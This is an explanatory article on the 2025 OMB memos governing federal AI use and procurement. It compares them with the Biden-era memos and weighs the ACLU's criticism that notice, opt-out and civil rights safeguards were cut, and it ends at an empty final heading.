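# The ACLU's Criticism of the OMB Memos on Federal AI Use and Procurement (M-25-21 and M-25-22)

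## What do the two memos require of federal agencies?

On 3 April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memos on how federal agencies use and buy artificial intelligence. OMB is the White House office that carries out the president's policies for the internal running of the executive branch. Besides its budget work, it sends memos to agency heads on matters like technology and procurement. M-25-21 governs the use of AI and M-25-22 governs its purchase. They replaced two Biden-era memos, M-24-10 and M-24-18.

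The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a nonprofit that litigates and lobbies over constitutional rights, had asked OMB to keep the Biden-era safeguards. It welcomed the ones OMB kept but objected that OMB had cut transparency and civil rights protections. The White House (2025) promised looser rules and "strong protections" for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Whether the memos provide those protections depends a good deal on their definitions and qualifiers.

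### Legal basis

An OMB memo is an instruction from the president's office to the agencies beneath it. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, call the AI memos "binding guidance" (Friedler contributed to M-24-10 while working in the Biden White House). A public commenter on M-24-10 doubted that OMB had the authority to make agencies stop using non-compliant AI. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), citing two recent statutes on government AI and a much older power to set binding policy on how agencies manage information.

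The memos have their origins in the last weeks of the first Trump administration. In December 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), which set nine principles for federal AI use outside national security and defense, including accuracy, transparency and accountability. Biden left the order in place. Later that month the AI in Government Act of 2020 became law. *Guidance for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the act's text in the U.S. Code, required OMB to send every agency head a memo on AI within 270 days.

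OMB missed that deadline by about two and a half years. In the meantime, Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act (2022), which told OMB to draw on the principles of Executive Order 13960. The act, as codified, also directed OMB to find a way to align AI contracts with the guidance, and the purchasing memos stem from that instruction. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 then called for minimum risk management practices. OMB issued M-24-10 in March 2024 and M-24-18 that September.

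Trump revoked Biden's order soon after returning to office. On 23 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which gave OMB 60 days to revise both memos to fit a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance"; OMB took 70 days. Repealing the memos outright would have been awkward because two statutes require OMB to issue guidance of this kind.

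Footnote 4 of M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), states that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Someone who loses a benefit because an agency skipped a required test therefore can't sue under the memo alone. They would need to rely on another law, such as the constitutional guarantee of due process or the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review agency decisions. Those laws still apply in full, because agencies must follow the memo in addition to existing law.

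That leaves enforcement to OMB. In late 2023, some commenters on the draft of M-24-10 asked OMB to make agencies' budgets depend on compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that in its March 2024 reply. M-25-21 has no budget penalty for noncompliance either.

### High-impact AI

Much of M-25-21 is about getting agencies to use more AI. Every agency must have a Chief AI Officer to oversee its AI use, and the larger agencies must also publish an AI strategy and convene a governance board. With some exceptions, agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. The safeguards that concern the ACLU apply to a smaller class of uses, which OMB calls high-impact AI.

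A use of AI is high-impact when it passes a two-part test. The AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of these:

- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
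- their access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

The second part is broad. The first does most of the narrowing, and OMB never defines "principal basis". It offers two hints, and they pull against each other. A use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so putting an official in the loop doesn't settle the matter. But footnote 27 allows that AI can sit inside a high-stakes process without being high-impact, if its output isn't actually a principal basis for the decision. (OMB doesn't even keep the wording steady. In M-25-22 it restates the definition with "the primary basis", which sounds narrower, while claiming to give the same meaning.)

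The fullest official reading so far came in August 2026 from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), written in consultation with OMB, focuses on what actually justifies a decision. Suppose an AI tool summarises an applicant's documents against the job's requirements. If an official then reviews the underlying documents and decides on that basis, OPM would generally not count the tool as high-impact. If officials simply ratify the tool's output, it is high-impact, regardless of the written procedure. OPM's blog post *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* describes a milder case, in which software highlights the relevant lines of a résumé. Such software supports the decision without becoming its basis, provided the official considers the whole package.

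Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, was uneasy about this. He generally welcomed the guidance in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), but pointed out that a tool can weigh heavily on an outcome and still escape the high-impact label. Summaries and recommendations about a candidate will "pretty logically" bear on who gets the job. His worry has force, because a summary steers what a busy official looks at.​

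OPM's test also depends on the documented record, and the agency that decides whether its own tool is high-impact writes that record.

To reduce the guesswork, OMB lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include:

- deciding applications for federal benefits, or detecting fraud in them
- identifying people by their faces in law enforcement
- assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who seek entry, asylum or release from detention
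- diagnosing patients
- hiring, firing or disciplining federal employees

An agency can rebut the presumption if an official documents why a particular use doesn't meet the definition and notifies the Chief AI Officer, who must give OMB the determination on request and can overturn it at any time. The agency must also publish a summary. Agencies will usually argue that the output isn't a "principal basis," so these cases also depend on how that undefined phrase is interpreted.

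### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use, agencies must do seven things.

1. Test the system before deployment, under conditions that reflect the results they expect in the real world, and prepare plans to reduce the risks. An agency that can't see a vendor's code, model or data still has to test. It can query the service and observe the outputs, or send the vendor evaluation data and get the results back.

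2. Complete an AI impact assessment before deployment and update it over the system's life. The assessment covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the costs, and the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned mitigation for harms such as unlawful discrimination. Someone inside the agency who took no part in development must review it. That reviewer can raise concerns but has no veto: the comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk.

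3. Monitor the system once it is running, with testing and periodic human review "where feasible". Agencies are looking for declining performance, security problems and possible violations of privacy or civil rights law, including ones that appear because the system or its setting has changed.

4. Train the people who operate it, periodically and on the specific system, so that they can interpret its output and manage the risks.

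5. Provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, plus a fail-safe where practicable. OMB doesn't insist on human approval of every action. An automatic safety mechanism may have to act before anyone could approve it.

6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency may extend an appeals process it already has.

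7. Let end users and the public submit feedback, again "where appropriate", and use it in decisions about the system. Surveys, public hearings and requests for comment all qualify.

Agencies must carry out testing, impact assessments and training, but they have some discretion over when to offer appeals and seek public feedback, the two practices that reach people outside the agency.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality", though Chief AI Officers can grant waivers and limited pilots are exempt. OMB tracks compliance partly through the annual inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to answer questions about each fully deployed high-impact use, including whether they have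 tested it, assessed it and arranged an appeal process. Agencies report on themselves, and most of the questions are multiple-choice.

### What falls outside

M-25-21 doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system, which federal law defines roughly as a system used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. Other policies govern those systems. In June 2026, for instance, Trump issued a directive on AI for national security agencies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, described it as a call for deeper partnerships with AI companies.

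Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the seven practices, even for AI outside national security systems, although OMB encourages them to follow the practices. The Defense Department does not have to inventory its individual AI uses, but the practices apply to its high-impact AI, except in national security systems and its intelligence components.

Before the current memos existed, commenters on the draft of M-24-10 feared that agencies could shield law enforcement or immigration tools by classifying them as national security systems. OMB answered that federal law limits the grounds for doing so and that agencies shouldn't make the designation lightly. The limits offer some reassurance, but they still depend on agencies to apply them honestly.

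### Buying AI under M-25-22

Agencies buy much of their AI, and they can't test or assess a system if the vendor withholds the necessary information. M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), therefore makes the safeguards part of the purchase. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to existing contracts when an agency exercises an option to renew or extend them after that date.

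Before approaching the market, an agency must identify the reasonably foreseeable uses of the system and, as far as practicable, make an early judgment on whether any will be high-impact. If so, it should disclose that in the solicitation where practicable, and it must tell vendors what documentation they will have to supply, such as enough descriptive information to complete the impact assessment. Agencies must also test the proposed systems, to the greatest extent practicable, before choosing one.

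The contract then has to let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, perhaps every quarter or twice a year. The agency must use data it has defined itself for independent evaluations, and the vendor should not be able to see that data. A vendor that knows the test data can tune its product to pass. Vendors must allow the access and time this takes. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it has to supervise them closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

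OMB also requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from using an agency's non-public inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Vendors may collect and keep agency data only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it.

M-25-22 also requires contracts to ensure compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices for high-impact uses. M-25-21 itself places no duties on vendors, so their obligation to cooperate comes from the contract.

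M-25-22 also exempts the intelligence agencies entirely, along with AI for national security systems. It does not cover common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, or AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally while doing other work. OMB tells agencies to consider whether a solicitation should require contractors to disclose such incidental use.

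## What did the ACLU ask for, and what did it say about the new memos?

The ACLU began lobbying OMB on federal AI before M-24-10 was final. In 2023 it wanted stronger safeguards than OMB had proposed. By March 2025 it was trying to stop OMB from scrapping the existing safeguards, which probably largely explains why its response to the new memos was mild.

### Asking for more, 2023–24

OMB published a draft of M-24-10 in November 2023 and invited comments. The ACLU (2023) sent 26 pages on 5 December. It liked much of the draft, including the rule that agencies should not use AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweigh the risks. But it wanted the memo to cover more systems and give agencies fewer ways to avoid its requirements.

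The ACLU asked OMB to state explicitly that the memo bound law enforcement and immigration agencies. One of its examples was a risk assessment that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used since 2012 to help decide whom to detain during deportation proceedings. According to research the ACLU quoted, the tool became "a means of imposing detention in nearly all cases". The ACLU also objected to the blanket exclusion of national security systems. It argued that, at the very least, neither Biden's executive order nor the Advancing American AI Act stopped OMB from applying the minimum practices to the intelligence agencies' other AI.

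The ACLU wanted the rules to cover simple software and federally funded state programs too. Idaho, for example, used an algorithm to set Medicaid benefits, and it cut some people's benefits by more than 30 percent without explanation. The state and its vendor claimed that the workings were a trade secret. The ACLU's Idaho affiliate eventually won in court and learned that the system was "a set of formulas in a fairly basic Microsoft Excel spreadsheet". OMB's draft might not have covered this system, both because a state ran it and because a spreadsheet might not count as AI.

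The ACLU also defended the draft's coverage of AI that merely influences a human decision. It described a model that gives college students a risk score. Academic advisers still make up their own minds, but the score can colour their view of a student from the start. (This is close to the worry Anex-Ries later raised about hiring tools under M-25-21.)

The ACLU asked OMB to define "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", one of the draft's two grounds for waiving a practice. It wrote that the ordinary difficulty of shutting down a harmful system shouldn't qualify.

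Some of the ACLU's most detailed requests were about notice. The draft required agencies to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, but only encouraged agencies to explain the decision. The ACLU wanted explanations to be mandatory. It cited *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 welfare benefits case in which the Supreme Court held that a decision-maker should give reasons and indicate the evidence. It also urged OMB to consider requiring notice before an agency uses the AI. A disabled job applicant who learns about the AI only after being rejected has lost the chance to ask for an accommodation.

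On discrimination, the ACLU wanted agencies to also check for effects on historically marginalised groups that federal law doesn't protect. It gave source of income, education level and criminal history as examples of unprotected characteristics. It did not devote a section to opting out.

OMB released the final M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, and the ACLU responded the same day. It praised the "appropriately broad scope" of the uses that OMB presumed to affect rights and safety, and welcomed the greater openness about waivers that it had requested. But it said that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut the memorandum's protections", and it complained that the rules did not cover state agencies, even when they took federal money. Cody Venzke, the ACLU's senior policy counsel, called the memo "an important step, but only a step". The Brennan Center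 for Justice, in *Federal Government Announces New Rules on Artificial Intelligence; Brennan Center Reacts* (2024), also welcomed the safeguards and warned of loopholes.

### The letter of 6 March 2025

In a commentary early in Trump's second term, after he ordered OMB to revise the memos, Venzke and Olga Akselrod, a senior counsel in the ACLU's Racial Justice Program, wrote that Trump was "set to completely roll back the fledgling protections" of the Biden years. They attributed the rollback partly to the influence of large technology companies.

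The ACLU was more diplomatic with OMB itself. On 6 March 2025 it led a coalition of 13 organisations that wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought. The other signers included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the National Urban League and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, itself a coalition of more than 250 national groups. In the letter, the ACLU (2025) and its co-signers called M-24-10 "a functional, effective compromise", a noticeably warmer verdict than the ACLU's own a year earlier.

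The ACLU's coalition asked Vought to keep the memo's minimum practices and its AI use case inventories, along with the related transparency rules. A separate coalition wrote to him the same day about inventories alone, in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025). The ACLU's coalition gave three reasons for its request.

1. AI is already reshaping American life, including the government's own work. The public needs to see how agencies make decisions about people in order to curb abuses of free speech, civil liberties and civil rights, and the minimum practices make agencies analyse and reduce the risks.

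2. Federal law mandates the provisions. The Advancing American AI Act requires each agency to keep an inventory. The AI in Government Act requires OMB to issue guidance on best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects.

3. Trump's first administration laid the foundations. His 2020 executive order told agencies to use AI in ways that foster public trust and protect civil rights, and it created the first framework for inventories. In another memo that year, M-21-06, OMB recognised that disclosure can increase trust in AI.

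The legal argument is strong for inventories but weaker for the minimum practices. A duty to issue guidance on discrimination leaves OMB a lot of room to decide what the guidance contains, and neither provision the coalition cited requires agencies to notify individuals or let them opt out.

The appeal to Trump's first term was shrewd, since Vought was already running OMB when it issued M-21-06. But that memo concerned how agencies should regulate AI outside government. It supports the general principle of transparency but gives little guidance on what an agency owes people when it uses AI on them.

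The coalition based its case for notice partly on due process, the constitutional principle that the government may not deprive someone of life, liberty or property without notice and an opportunity to contest the decision. It wrote that M-24-10's transparency provisions "comport with" that principle, but it did not argue that the Constitution requires an agency to disclose its use of AI. An agency that tells someone it has denied their benefits, and how to appeal, has arguably given notice even if it never mentions an algorithm. Still, the Idaho case shows how hard it is to contest a calculation without knowing what produced it.

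On the minimum practices, the coalition wanted agencies to keep testing AI in conditions as close as possible to actual use. A system can cause harm because of its training data, an agency's use of it in an unexpected setting, or operators misreading its output. Testing the software by itself may miss the last two problems.

The coalition also wanted independent review. The ACLU's 2023 comments give an example from the private sector, in which borrowers who had attended historically Black colleges were charged more under a lending model. The model did not use the identity of the particular college, but it grouped colleges by the average test scores of incoming students. An outside organisation discovered the effect when it analysed the system.

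The coalition asked OMB to retain two more commitments: agencies should weigh benefits against risks in their impact assessments, and they should monitor systems in use and stop using any whose risks they could not reduce to an acceptable level. The coalition mentioned opt-out only once, alongside public feedback and human review, as something that "can provide additional safeguards".

In the letter, the coalition did not repeat the ACLU's earlier requests for OMB to cover national security systems and state programs, make explanations mandatory, or require notice before use. It defended what already existed, often on the grounds of avoiding waste and protecting taxpayers' money.

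### The press release of 4 April 2025

The memos are dated 3 April. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *White House releases guidance for AI acquisition and use in government* (2025), OMB circulated them to agencies that day and released them on 7 April. But the ACLU's *Press Releases* (2025) page is dated 4 April, and the ACLU wrote there that the administration had released the guidance "today".

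Most of what the ACLU wrote was favourable. It said OMB had maintained "several critical safeguards". Agencies still had to test AI before deployment, conduct impact assessments and ongoing monitoring, provide human oversight, offer remedies and appeals, and discontinue AI that was not safe or fair enough. The ACLU noted that the high-impact category covered some of the most important areas of people's lives, and said the guidance would help ensure that AI is "trustworthy and accountable".

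Venzke's first comment was also approving. He said agencies must make sure AI is "up to the task, fair, and safe" before using it to decide who gets a job, a mortgage or federal benefits, and must stop using it when it isn't. He credited OMB with recognising that AI has to use taxpayers' resources efficiently and work for the American people.

In two sentences of criticism, the ACLU said that OMB had eliminated "some key protections that previously supported transparency and civil rights enforcement", including "express notice of adverse actions made by AI systems", and that removing this notice weakened transparency for the people affected. Venzke added that the ACLU would monitor how agencies applied the guidance and push for stronger guardrails where OMB had scaled protections back.

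So the ACLU's general charge is broader than the evidence it gave. It wrote of "protections" but identified only one, which it presented as a loss of transparency, and it gave no example of a lost protection for civil rights enforcement. The charge may still be right, and a short press release has limited room for evidence, but readers have to check the memos themselves to test it.

The ACLU also left out much of what the coalition had asked for a month earlier.

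| What the coalition asked OMB to keep | What the ACLU said in April |
|---|---|
| Notice of adverse decisions | Removed |
| Testing in real-world conditions | Pre-deployment testing remains; nothing on real-world conditions |
| Independent review | Nothing |
| Impact assessments that weigh benefits against risks | Assessments remain; nothing on the weighing |
| Ongoing monitoring | Remains |
| A duty to stop using harmful AI | Remains |
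| Human review | Human oversight, remedies and appeals remain |
| Opt-out | Nothing |
| Public feedback | Nothing |
| AI use case inventories | Nothing |
| The practices in M-24-18, on buying AI | Nothing |

The ACLU didn't mention national security either, although this had been its main complaint about M-24-10 and OMB had again exempted national security systems. The ACLU didn't explain why its criticism was milder this time, but a likely reason is that it had feared a complete rollback and OMB kept most of the minimum practices.

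The ACLU had written little about opt-out before, so its silence on the subject is less surprising. It does not appear to have criticised the loss of opt-out elsewhere, though it may have done so privately.

The ACLU described the guidance as covering agencies' "uses" of AI and did not discuss procurement. It may not have seen M-25-22, the procurement memo, by 4 April, and there is no sign that it published any criticism of that memo elsewhere. Its criticism therefore concerns only M-25-21.

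Procurement had never been central to the ACLU's work on the memos. In 2023 the ACLU called it "crucial" that M-24-10 cover contractors and purchased AI, but said the draft already contemplated this. Nine groups then combined their requests in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum* (2024), which gives page references to each group's comments. None of the references under procurement are to the ACLU's comments. When OMB asked for advice on buying AI that spring, the ACLU did not sign either of two joint responses from civil society groups: The Leadership Conference's *The Center for Civil Rights and Technology's Comments to OMB* (2024) and EPIC and the Brennan Center for Justice's *Comments Regarding the Office of Management and Budget's Request for Information* (2024). The request to preserve M-24-18's practices appears in a footnote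 of the March 2025 letter.

Washington Technology's *Industry awaits how OMB AI guidance on paper will be implemented* presented the ACLU as sharing the Center for Democracy & Technology's doubts about whether agencies would follow the rules. It quoted Venzke at length but didn't mention the loss of notice, the one protection the ACLU had named.

The ACLU was soon treating M-25-21 as a standard it could hold agencies to. In Axios' *DHS crashes into Trump's AI in government roadmap* (2025), published on 15 April, Venzke discussed two projects at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). One was an agreement to obtain tax data on people suspected of being in the country illegally. If DHS was looking for a John Smith, Venzke said, the tax agency would have to work out which one, probably with help from AI. The other was a plan to screen immigrants' social media accounts with automated tools.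 Venzke argued that if the administration was serious about trustworthy innovation, it would make these technologies meet the memo's requirements. He had seen no testing or reporting on them. DHS still had almost a year to document its compliance, so the lack of published tests did not put it in breach.

### A harsher response from a co-signer

The Leadership Conference was much less welcoming. In *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, Wildgen acknowledged that the guidance was "strong in some areas" and that it reaffirmed a commitment to trust, safety and fairness. But she wrote that it left out "critical language around explicit civil rights enforcement and transparency" and could allow faulty and harmful AI.

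Much of Wildgen's anger was about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation then led by Elon Musk. When OMB issued the guidance, DOGE was reportedly using AI to decide which public servants and resources to cut. Wildgen also cited allegations that DOGE was using AI to look for federal workers who opposed Trump. She called DOGE "untethered and unaccountable" and expected it to remain so even if Musk left. The ACLU's release did not mention Musk or DOGE.

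Her complaint about the memo itself is nearly the same as the ACLU's, but she didn't mention the lost notice or name any other missing clause. Neither organisation named a civil rights enforcement provision that OMB had cut.

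## Did the new memos weaken the safeguards?

The new memos weakened the safeguards, although OMB kept most of the earlier memos' structure. OMB deleted the clauses that required agencies to tell people when they were using AI on them, or to let them choose a human instead. It also loosened several of the duties it kept, especially those on discrimination.

The Biden-era memo M-24-10, which Young (2024) issued under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set out nine minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety, and six more for rights-impacting AI alone. M-25-21 has seven. The count overstates the change because OMB merged the old categories into high-impact AI and folded several practices together, so comparing individual clauses is a better guide to what changed.

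| M-24-10 | M-25-21 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using AI that doesn't comply | Same | Kept |
| Waivers on two grounds, from the Chief AI Officer only | Same | Kept |
| Impact assessment | Same, plus a cost analysis and a signature accepting the risk | Kept |
| Human review and appeal, where practicable | Human review and appeal, when appropriate | Kept |
| Test in conditions as close as possible to actual use | Testing must "reflect expected real-world outcomes" | Narrowed |
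| Human review of running systems at least once a year | Periodic review, where feasible | Narrowed |
| Test for disparities between demographic groups | Plan to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination | Narrowed |
| No use unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Document benefits and impacts | Narrowed |
| Consult affected communities | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate | Narrowed |
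| Notice when people use a service that relies on AI | None, except in pilots | Removed |
| Adverse-decision notice | None | Removed |
| Opt-out | None, except in pilots | Removed |

M-24-10 gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt its practices, unless OMB granted an extension. OMB rescinded the memo only four months after that deadline, and agencies then had until April 2026 to bring the same systems up to the new standards.

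### Notice and opt-out

M-24-10 required agencies to give people "reasonable and timely notice" when they were dealing with a service that relied on AI likely to affect them. Wherever feasible, the notice had to come before the AI took any action that significantly affected them. The ACLU had asked for something similar in 2023, but in April 2025 it didn't mention the loss of this early notice.

The ACLU did mention the adverse-decision notice, which required agencies to tell people when AI led to a decision against them, give them a way to get in touch, and explain any right to appeal. Young let agencies delay the notice in some cases. During an active law enforcement investigation, for example, an agency might wait until shortly before a trial. The ACLU also wanted mandatory explanations, but Young only required agencies to give those that other rules already required.

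The opt-out had more exceptions than the adverse-decision notice. Agencies had to offer a convenient way to choose a human alternative, but only where practicable. They didn't have to offer it at all for AI they used solely to deal with fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation. A Chief AI Officer could also waive the requirement if the human alternative would be less fair, or if offering one would impose "undue hardship on the agency". With so many exceptions, it's hard to know how many people would have used the opt-out. The notice would probably have reached more people, so its removal is the greater loss.

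### A refused benefit and a fraud flag

Suppose a federal agency uses software to score a man's claim for disability benefits and denies the claim based on the score. Under both memos, this use of AI is presumed to need safeguards, and the agency must test the software and assess its impact before using it.

Under M-24-10, an agency using AI software to score applicants would have had to tell them about it, before scoring them if possible, and offer them a human decision instead where practicable. It would also have had to check whether the software performed worse for some groups. If it refused an applicant, it would have had to tell them that AI had led to the refusal and how to appeal.

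Under M-25-21, a person whose claim an agency scored with software can still get a human review and an appeal, when appropriate. But the agency doesn't have to tell them at any stage that it used the software, and they can't ask for a human decision at the outset. The agency's AI use case inventory might list the software, but it wouldn't show whether the agency had used it on their claim.

Now suppose he already receives the benefit, and the agency stops his payments because software flagged him for fraud. OMB still presumes fraud detection to be high-impact. He hasn't lost a right to opt out, because M-24-10 exempted AI used solely for fraud work. But M-25-21 doesn't require the agency to tell him about the AI. M-24-10 would have required that, perhaps after a delay, since it gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example of a decision that called for notice.

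If the flag only prompts an investigator to open the flagged person's file, that person's position is weaker under either memo. The flag may not be an adverse decision by itself, and the agency can argue that it wasn't a principal basis for the investigator's decision.

In *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) use fraud determinations to explain why notice matters. They write that people could lose government services without "the knowledge to effectively contest such decisions". On this view, OMB has kept the right to appeal but removed the notice people need to use it.

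A defender of M-25-21 could reply that the man will hear about the decision anyway, because other law, including due process, often requires notice and reasons. The ACLU cited *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a welfare case. It concerned people who were already receiving benefits, so it fits the stopped payments better than the refused application.

This reply rebuts the claim that appeals are now worthless, since many agencies already let people appeal a decision however it was made. But people can be notified of a decision without being told that AI was involved. The man might spend his whole appeal arguing about his medical records when the fault lies in how the software read them. And if an agency creates a separate review for AI-enabled decisions, people won't know to ask for it unless someone tells them AI was used.

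### Discrimination

The ACLU did not name any civil rights protection that OMB had cut, but M-24-10 contained several. Agencies had to assess whether rights-impacting AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups in real-world conditions. Young also told them to look for proxies, data that can stand in for a protected characteristic such as race. The college test scores in the ACLU's lending example worked roughly this way. Agencies then had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or that decreased equity.

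OMB dropped these tests from M-25-21. Agencies must still describe any plans to reduce unlawful discrimination and any information in their data about legally protected groups. They must also monitor for violations of civil rights law. But an agency could do all of this without comparing the software's error rates for different groups.

M-24-10 had limits here too. Its specific ban on using discriminatory AI for agency decisions applied only when an agency couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. The memo called for agencies to mitigate other harmful bias, but the ban didn't cover it.

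OMB may have made some of these cuts to shorten the text. Friedler and Selbst count about 14,700 words in M-24-10 and 9,700 in M-25-21. M-24-10 had separate clauses on general monitoring and monitoring for discrimination, and the second could look redundant once OMB had merged its categories. Friedler and Selbst nevertheless conclude that OMB probably meant to weaken the protections, partly because the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear.

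A smaller edit also suggests weaker safeguards. M-24-10 listed outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect" among the factors that can make AI risky. M-25-21 drops the reference to effects and lists outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic".

Effects matter because of disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even when nobody intended the harm. Later in April 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which declares that disparate-impact liability "violates our Constitution". Friedler and Selbst reply that this is not current law. They also think disparate impact matters much more for algorithms than intentional discrimination does. A model can disadvantage a group through correlations in its data even if nobody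 designed it to.

The order makes the narrower wording of M-25-21 matter more. An agency must plan for "unlawful discrimination", but an official who accepts the president's view of the law could decide that a model with badly skewed results doesn't involve any.

### Weighing benefits and consulting the public

M-24-10 barred agencies from using AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks, and it required an independent reviewer to check this. The ACLU had praised the rule in the draft. Under M-25-21, the reviewer only identifies "potential concerns or gaps", and nobody has to find that the benefits outweigh the risks.

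OMB still tells agencies to stop using AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". This should end the use of dangerous systems, but it won't stop agencies from using a system with modest risks and almost no benefit.

M-25-21 also requires the agency to compare the AI with its existing processes. Under M-24-10, an agency that couldn't quantify the benefits was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than "alternative strategies", which could include a better process without AI. Friedler and Selbst can't tell whether OMB changed this wording to save space or to weaken the requirement.

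OMB more clearly weakened the consultation requirement. M-24-10 required agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, and told them not to use AI if the feedback convinced them that it would do more harm than good. Agencies didn't have to consult the target of a fraud investigation. M-25-21 requires agencies only to give people a way to submit feedback, where appropriate. An agency can comply by setting up a comment form that the people most affected may never see. OMB also removed outreach to federal employee groups and unions from its list of suggested consultation methods.

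### Who decides which AI is high-impact

The vague phrase "principal basis" was already in M-24-10, so OMB can't have narrowed the general definition by adding it. M-25-21 changed who applies that definition to the listed uses. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could decide that a listed use didn't need the safeguards. The officer couldn't delegate the decision, and had to base it on a documented risk assessment of the particular system and report it to OMB within 30 days.

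Under M-25-21, another official can make the decision, though the Chief AI Officer can overturn it. According to the main text, OMB sees the decision only on request, but a summary table at the end of the memo implies that agencies should report these decisions routinely. Elsewhere OMB tells agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept risks, so someone close to the project could make the decision.

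OMB also changed when the presumption applies. M-24-10 applied it to listed uses in which AI would control or significantly influence the outcome, while M-25-21 applies it to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Read literally, the presumption now applies only after someone has determined that the AI is a principal basis for the decision, which is the main question in deciding whether a use is high-impact.

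OMB also shortened the list, removing election infrastructure, emotion detection and a range of education uses, such as software that detects cheating. These uses can still be high-impact if they meet the general definition, and Friedler and Selbst find the overall coverage largely consistent.

### Pilots and waivers

M-25-21 adds an exemption for pilots. A pilot of "limited scale and duration" doesn't have to follow the minimum practices if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies it, although the agency must still apply them where practicable. The memo doesn't limit how many people a pilot can involve or how many months it can last. M-24-10, the memo it replaced, also encouraged pilots, but as a final stage of testing with strong safeguards in place. Its exclusion for testing covered controlled conditions and generally not real-world use.

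M-25-21 keeps the notice and opt-out requirements only for pilot programs. When possible, agencies must let people who may interact with the AI opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision. Someone applying for benefits may therefore have more say over the use of AI during a pilot than after the system is fully deployed.

The rules on waivers have hardly changed. Under both memos, a Chief AI Officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate the decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. The ACLU asked OMB to define "unacceptable impediment" in 2023, but neither memo defines it. Its 2024 objection to waivers therefore applies equally to M-25-21.

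### Contracts

The purchasing memos have similar aims. The White House promised in *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024) that M-24-18 would help agencies manage risks, promote competition and organise how they buy AI. M-25-22 has much the same three themes, with more emphasis on buying American.

Neither procurement memo, M-24-18 or its replacement M-25-22, has its own full set of safeguards for people affected by AI. M-24-18 required purchases to comply with M-24-10, and M-25-22 requires contracts to ensure compliance with M-25-21's practices for high-impact AI. M-25-21's cuts to the safeguards therefore also apply to AI that agencies buy. Suppose a company sells an agency the software that scored the disability claim. M-24-10 gave the agency a reason to demand an opt-out feature and data on how the software performed for different groups.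 The agency can still ask for both, but the minimum practices no longer require them.

M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), was also stricter about contracts that agencies had already signed. It required agencies to identify contracts involving rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI by 1 November 2024 and bring them into compliance by 1 December. M-25-22 applies to an existing contract only when the agency renews or extends it. Until then, the agency's use of the AI must still comply with M-25-21, but the contract might not require the vendor to help.

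M-24-18 included additional practices for generative AI and for biometric systems, which identify people by features such as their faces. OMB has left those subjects to later "playbooks".

### Continuity or retreat?

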